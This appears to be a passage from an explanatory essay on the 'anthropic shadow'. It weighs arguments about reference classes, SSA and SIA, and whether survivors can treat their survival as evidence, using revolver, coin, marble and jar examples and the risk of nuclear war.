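The gap can be large if many more people live after the danger than before it. Finnveden thought it would never be large unless one changed the reference class, which is true when equal numbers live before and after. But if each surviving planet goes on to have 100 billion people instead of one billion, the high-risk universe has 200 billion people and the low-risk one 9,100 billion, and SSA favours low risk by only 2:1 after the war. Someone who accepts SSA, a shared level of risk and a long future for survivors will therefore reach a conclusion close to that of the shadow's defenders, by way of the doomsday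 argument.

### Is the narrow class reasonable?

Finnveden described a version of the narrow reference class that changes over time. At each stage of history, you count as a random draw from the people at the same stage on every young civilisation's planet. If many planets share the same risk, a person who uses this class gives even odds both before and after the war, and so learns nothing from surviving it, an effect the doomsday argument doesn't have. Trammell had earlier said that a principle with this effect wouldn't be SSA and that nobody seemed to endorse it, but he then agreed that it might count as SSA with an unusual class. Finnveden skimmed the 2010 paper by Ćirković and colleagues for an argument in favour of such a class and found no mention of reference classes.

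Crisford objects in *Against Anthropic Shadow* that nobody can define the reference class outside a toy model. Aliens at "the same point in history" might be those whose planet is 4.5 billion years old, those whose life began 3.7 billion years ago, or those who have had language for 100,000 years. Crisford also appeals to a test from Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, that a respectable anthropic conclusion shouldn't depend much on the choice of class. Bostrom used this test against the doomsday argument, which needs a very inclusive class. The anthropic shadow, which Bostrom helped propose, also fails the test because it needs a very exclusive class.

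Not every conclusion on the other side passes the test. When 100 planets share the same risk, SSA gives either 48:1 or even odds depending on the reference class, so neither result passes. The 90:1 result for one planet or a mixture of planets does pass, because both reference classes give it.

The blogger Scott Alexander was more sympathetic to the narrow reference class in the discussion of Thomas's paper. He thought that there are probably many inhabited planets, and that accepting strange things about reference classes "seems like the price of admissions to anthropics". He concluded that the shadow isn't obviously true, although people had assumed it was, but that it might be true with about as much weirdness as the other anthropic paradoxes. Trammell expected any principle that could produce the shadow to have considerably stranger implications than SSA or SIA.

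In Taylor's example, if your reference class contains only people who live after the first cold war, you ignore having survived that war but would treat surviving a second as strong evidence. To avoid this, you would have to redefine the class after each danger, and then your later self would reason in a way your present self rejects.

Taylor credits Michael Vassar with a further, factual objection in the case of nuclear war. Such a war probably wouldn't kill everyone, so if nuclear wars were common, most people should find evidence of one in their past. This matters even with the narrow class. Suppose each war in the 100-planet example leaves a tenth of the planet's population alive. Of the people alive afterwards, only about 9% in the high-risk universe live on a planet that escaped war, compared with 99% in the low-risk universe. Finding no sign of a past war therefore favours low risk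 by about 11:1.

### Turchin's defence

Alexey Turchin, writing with two anonymous co-authors in *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), gives a reason for choosing a narrow reference class. He argues that you should consider yourself a random draw only from people who are thinking about the same question. Hardly anybody thought about anthropic selection before the 1970s, so this class excludes hunter-gatherers and medieval scholars. This is less arbitrary than choosing a date to suit the conclusion, but it still produces a full shadow only if many planets share the same risk. Turchin also doesn't apply it that way to nuclear war. He treats survival as evidence, arguing that if such wars typically came within about ten years, we would be unlikely to find ourselves 75 years into the nuclear age.

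Turchin accepts that SIA rules out extreme shadows, such as vacuum collapse every 10,000 years, but thinks weaker ones remain. In one of his examples, 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving and 10 planets are perfectly safe. About 100 of the first kind and all 10 of the second survive, so a survivor is still ten times as likely to be on a risky planet as on a safe one.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that survival is misleading. Risky planets initially outnumbered safe ones by 1,000:1, and survival cut the ratio to 10:1, a hundredfold change in favour of safety. The survivor is still worried because the prior favoured risky planets so heavily. His other two objections also concern the prior. One is that asteroid impacts may have been necessary for intelligent life, since they probably helped to form the Moon and ended the dinosaurs, so that every habitable planet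 faces some risk of them. The other is that places where life spreads easily between stars may also be more dangerous. Both could be good reasons to expect a high rate of catastrophes, but an astronomer on a planet with no such risks could use them too.

The longer the record, the stronger these reasons would have to be. Turchin imagines a sterilising catastrophe with a half-life of 100 million years, so that half of the surviving planets succumb in each such period. The Earth's chance of lasting 4.5 billion years would be about 1 in 35 trillion. With a half-life of 200 million years, that chance would be about 6 million times as high (Turchin mistakenly gives 500 million times). Under SIA, someone would therefore need prior odds of more than 6 million to one in favour of the shorter half-life to go on believing in it.

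Turchin still held a similar view in 2025. In the comments on Karlin's essay, he called it an "anthropic miracle" that asteroids, supervolcanoes and runaway climate change had not destroyed life on Earth in 4 billion years. Another commenter replied that selection effects explain this no better than divine intervention does. That goes too far, because if there are enough planets, selection does explain why somebody lives on one that has had a long run of narrow escapes. But people on a planet with a naturally stable climate would also find 4 billion years of unbroken life, without that luck.

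## Whether survivors can use the evidence of their survival

The selection effect cancels out only if survivors may treat their own survival as evidence. In the comments under *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Jonas Moss argued that they may not. Moss distinguished a bird's-eye view, which includes every possible history, from a worm's-eye view, which includes only histories in which people still exist. Crisford's algebra is correct from the bird's-eye view, but Moss argued that people have the worm's-eye view, so they must first condition on existing. The chance of surviving then drops out of the calculation, leaving only the chance of the record given survival, and the upward adjustment returns.

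Moss imagined someone outside the universe who offers to show you the record of one world, but keeps drawing worlds until one with a blue sky turns up. You learn nothing from the blue sky, because you were bound to see one. Crisford replied that existence is different, at least if there is only one world. The person drawing worlds guarantees that you will see something, but nothing guaranteed that the only world would still have people in it.

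### Two guns

Crisford tested the disagreement with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. Crisford thought you could be fairly confident you had picked the safer gun. Moss found it obvious that you had learned nothing, and didn't trust intuitions about probability.

So Crisford asked what each of them would do if they had to play again. Moss should be indifferent between the guns, and would switch for a trivial reward. Crisford would keep the same gun. At the start of the game, a player who plans to keep the gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, roughly the chance of picking the safe gun first. A player who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because they are certain to fire the dangerous gun once. Among players who reach the second round, 99.8% of those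 who keep their gun survive it, compared with 0.2% of those who switch.

Moss then withdrew the objection. From the worm's-eye view extinction has probability zero, so nobody who takes that view consistently can plan for a future extinction. A player who conditions on surviving when estimating the risk, but not when deciding what to do about it, is incoherent. Moss was still uncomfortable with pretending that people could have observed their own non-existence.

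Crisford also pointed out that if existence is never surprising, the fact that physical constants seem fine-tuned for life can't be evidence for a multiverse. Some people would accept that consequence, and philosophers haven't settled the question. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) argues that the existence of life favors theories on which many histories are real, but concedes that the argument depends on treating life as evidence instead of conditioning on it from the beginning.

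### Planning before the danger

In the two-gun game, we compare plans that players could make before they are in danger. The same test works when something other than survival is at stake.

A coin has a zero on one side and a one on the other. You think it is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero. Before each flip, you forecast the chance x that it will land on one. If it does, you die. Whether or not you die, your friend Timmy gets cookies worth 1000(1 − (x − r)²) points, where r is the result, 0 or 1. You do best on average by giving your honest probability. The first seven flips have all landed on zero. What should you forecast for the eighth?

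If survival is no evidence, the two kinds of coin are still equally likely and the answer is 1/4. But suppose you had chosen your eighth forecast before the first flip. There was a 1/2 chance that the coin always lands on zero, in which case the forecast earns 1000(1 − x²). There was a 1/2 × 1/128 = 1/256 chance that the coin is fair and you live to make an eighth forecast, which then earns 1000(1 − x²/2 − (1 − x)²/2) on average. In every other case you are already dead, and it makes no difference what you had planned. You should therefore maximise

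1000 × [(1/2)(1 − x²) + (1/256)(1 − x²/2 − (1 − x)²/2)].

The maximum is at x = 1/258. Ordinary updating gives the same answer, since after seven zeros the odds are 128:1 against a fair coin, and a fair coin lands on 1 half the time. If Timmy planned to say 1/4, he would score about 30 points lower, out of roughly 500.

This doesn't depend on the details of the coin. Suppose that people who die carry on as ghosts who can't do anything. Every plan has the same payoff as before, so the best plan is the same. But the ghost version has no selection effect, because nobody stops existing. Anyone who wants to make good decisions should therefore decide in advance not to use the anthropic shadow.

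A person can follow this advice without counting survival as evidence. In the 2024 discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter called quila suggested leaving the probability of a high risk at 50% and considering how often your choice would matter in each case. In the earlier Cold War example, a planet has a 1% chance of surviving if the risk is high and a 90% chance if it is low. A choice made after the war is therefore 90 times as likely to matter if the risk is low, so if the stakes are otherwise similar, you would act like someone who has updated 90:1 in favor of low risk. With 100 planets that share the same risk, about one survives if the risk is high and 90 if it is low, so the ratio is the same, and you don't need a reference class. This only works if you care about the total effect of your choice on all the surviving planets. If you cared only about how things went on the average survivor,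 you would act on even odds.

The planning argument only works if somebody is around before the danger to make the plan. People born after the Cold War couldn't have planned for it. They could imagine what they would have chosen before they were born, but there is no particular reason why a person who doesn't exist yet should share their priors. This may not matter much for the Cold War, since it would be odd if survival were evidence only for people above a certain age. But the 2010 shadow paper was mostly about asteroids and supervolcanoes in the distant past, when nobody was around to plan. For those, the case against the shadow has to rest on the cancellation and the results for SSA and SIA.

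### Long runs of luck

The shadow may seem most plausible after a series of strange escapes. Suppose a new particle collider breaks down ten times in a row, each time just before it would have started. People would seemingly have to suspect that it would have destroyed the world, and that they were in one of the few histories in which it never ran.

Suppose a collider that might be deadly breaks down ten times in a row. If each breakdown had a 1% chance, all ten had a chance of 1 in 10^20 whether the collider was deadly or harmless, so the breakdowns don't favour either possibility. They do favour any explanation that made breakdowns likely, such as a saboteur. Forum users call a hidden cause that keeps preventing disaster an "anthropic angel". Someone who initially gave a perfectly reliable saboteur only a one-in-a-trillion chance should, after ten breakdowns, consider sabotage 100 million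 times as likely as coincidence.

If an angel has stopped the collider ten times, it will probably stop it again. A long run of escapes is therefore a reason to expect another, whereas believers in the anthropic shadow usually fear that their luck is about to run out. The same reasoning would apply if a forgetful person's favourite hat kept turning up after near losses, and nobody would worry about a shadow in that case.

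*Learning Russian Roulette* makes this kind of reasoning look dangerous. You remember surviving many rounds with one bullet in six chambers, while about a sixth of the other players died each time. On hypothesis A, everyone has a 1/6 chance of dying each round. On hypothesis B, everyone except you has that chance, and you can't die. Each round you survive favours B by 6:5 under both SSA and SIA, and nothing you could live to see would count against it. If you initially gave B a one-in-a-trillion chance, you would think it more likely than not after 152 rounds, and would go on playing.

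One commenter answered that survivors should use the prior probability of immunity. If one person in a trillion is immune, then about half of those who survive 152 rounds are immune, so it is reasonable for them to suspect it. If nobody is immune, survivors who suspect they are immune are wrong, but only about one player in a trillion gets that far. Refusing to update on survival wouldn't solve the problem. The post acknowledges that this would only leave the odds between A and B unchanged, and you would still learn nothing about yourself from the other players' deaths.

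Karlin suggests that a war may be more likely than it looks if it would delay dangerous AI. This idea relies on something like an angel. In 2025, he used it to recommend contingency plans for a war over Taiwan, such as a long stay in Latin America, though he says such plans would be wise even without the shadow. A commenter objected that the war would delay advanced AI by only about five years, and that the delay would have to last around a thousand years for observers after the war to greatly outnumber those before it.

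### Evidence that can't change your mind

Another defence of the shadow is that even if survival is evidence, survivors can't use it. The argument uses another example with a gun, in which nobody dies.

A revolver with six chambers holds between one and five bullets. Each round, you spin the drum and fire at an antique vase. You get $100 if the chamber is empty, but a bullet destroys the vase and ends the game. You can stop at any point and keep the vase, which is worth, say, $300. Because you spin the drum every time, the danger is the same in each round. If you knew the number of bullets, you would either stop immediately or play until the vase broke, which earns an average of $500 if there is one bullet and $20 if there are five.

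While you are still playing, you have seen only empty chambers. These can make the gun seem safer but never more dangerous, so they give you no reason to stop. If you should have stopped, you find out only after the vase is broken. Defenders of the anthropic shadow conclude that you get no useful information during the game, and that death is only one of the outcomes that end your chance to learn.

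They are right that a voluntary player will never learn to quit in this game. But a player can update their beliefs without changing strategy. If the gun could also have held six bullets, one empty chamber would have ruled that out, and it is hard to see why it shouldn't also count against five. If one to five bullets are equally likely at the start, landing on an empty chamber five times raises the probability of a single bullet from 20% to 71%.

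Small changes to the game also make the information useful. With equal probabilities, playing on is worth $174 on average at the start, so you should take the $300 vase. But suppose you have to play five rounds before you can choose. If the vase survives them, playing on is worth about $405 on average, so you should continue. This is closer to humanity's situation, since nobody got to choose whether to face past risks.

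Or suppose the gun starts with one bullet, and after each empty chamber somebody tosses a coin to decide whether to secretly add another. The vase is now worth $120. After four rounds, a player who ignores the vase's survival expects three bullets and stops. A player who takes it into account expects about 2.6, because the vase would probably have broken if there had been many more. Playing a fifth round and then stopping is worth about $124 to this player, slightly more than the vase.

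A more complicated version of the game seems to support the anthropic shadow. Three of the six chambers are always loaded, but an unknown share of the bullets are blanks, which leave the vase intact. In the earlier notation, p is 1/2 and the share of blanks is q. Suppose you have fired 100 times and had 67 empty chambers and 33 blanks. Players who are still in the game typically have this record when q is 1/2, so a player who takes survival for granted will estimate q at 1/2. If q is 1/2, that estimate is correct, whereas ordinary updating from a uniform prior gives about 0.97.

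But with q at 1/2, only about 3 players in 10 trillion survive 100 rounds. If all the bullets are blanks, everyone survives, and about 1 in 4,300 players gets exactly 33 blanks. Surviving 100 rounds with 33 blanks is 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, times as likely if q is 1 as if it is 1/2. A method that works well for the survivors at each value of q can still mislead most survivors overall, because nearly all of them come from the safer games.

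Dynomight uses two bags of marbles to argue that evidence can be useful even if it could only have pushed you one way. One bag has nine blue marbles and one red, and the other has one blue and nine red. You pick a bag at random and look at one marble. You can then pay $50 to receive $10 for every blue marble in the bag. If you saw blue, you should accept, because the bag is worth $82 on average. In a second version, anyone who sees red dies before the offer. The offer is still a good deal for those who get it, even though all of them have seen blue.

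### Jack, Jill and the jar

In September 2024, Will Howard made a related objection in the discussion of Thomas's paper. In his example, Jack draws a ball from a jar each round and replaces it. If it is red, he goes extinct. After some number of rounds, he must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of extinction. Jill plays the same game, but her early draws are only practice. Both initially think 15% of the balls are red, but the true figure is 20%.

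After many rounds, Jill will have seen plenty of red balls and will choose the fixed risk. If Jack gets to choose, he will have seen only green balls. If he updates on them, he will think red balls are very rare and draw again, whatever is in the jar. Howard concluded that Jack would do better to stick with his prior, because any Jack who gets to choose has a misleadingly good record.

Lukas Finnveden asked whether Howard thought that Jack and Jill should have different beliefs given the same evidence, or make different choices despite having the same beliefs and preferences. The next day Howard withdrew the objection. He had missed that more Jacks survive in worlds where red balls are rare, and that ordinary updating accounts for this exactly. He had also simulated the game, and updating gave Jack the best strategy in the settings he tried, though he hadn't proved that there were no exceptions.

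For example, suppose the jar is equally likely to have 5% or 25% red balls, an average of 15%. Of 1,000 Jacks with each jar, about 599 with the 5% jar and 56 with the 25% jar survive ten rounds. If all the survivors draw again, about 44 die. If they all take the fixed 10% risk instead, about 66 die. The survivors with the 25% jar would be better off taking the fixed risk, but they can't tell which jar they have.

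### How much survival shows

*Anthropics made easy?* says it is obviously true that surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous, though the evidence may be weak.

The prior determines how weak this evidence is, as Dynomight illustrates with two boxes of revolvers. In the first box, half the revolvers are empty and half are fully loaded. If you pick one, fire it at your head and survive, you know that it is empty. In the second box, every revolver has three bullets in its six chambers, so surviving tells you nothing about the next shot. You had a 50% chance of dying in both cases, but you were unsure what kind of gun you had only in the first.

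Dynomight starts by estimating the risk of nuclear war at 1% per year, based on a 4% yearly chance of a crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis and a 25% chance that such a crisis leads to war. At that rate, 62 years without nuclear war would still have a 54% chance, so those years lower the estimate by only about a third, even with a broad prior. Dynomight prefers the broad prior because geopolitics is too complicated for anyone to be confident that the risk is almost exactly 1%. A thousand years without nuclear war would be much stronger evidence, since their chance at 1% per year would be only about 1 in 23,000.

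These calculations assume that the risk stays constant. Crisford limits *Against Anthropic Shadow* to events for which there is no good reason to think the risk has changed much. A constant risk is more plausible for supervolcanoes than for dangers that people create. When a commenter on *Learning Russian Roulette* compared developing advanced AI to playing repeated rounds of the game, another replied that the risk from AI obviously increases over time. The risk of nuclear war could also increase. If the annual risk had been 0.5% for decades and rose to 2% last year, people would probably still have a long record of peace, but they could learn very little from it about the new risk.
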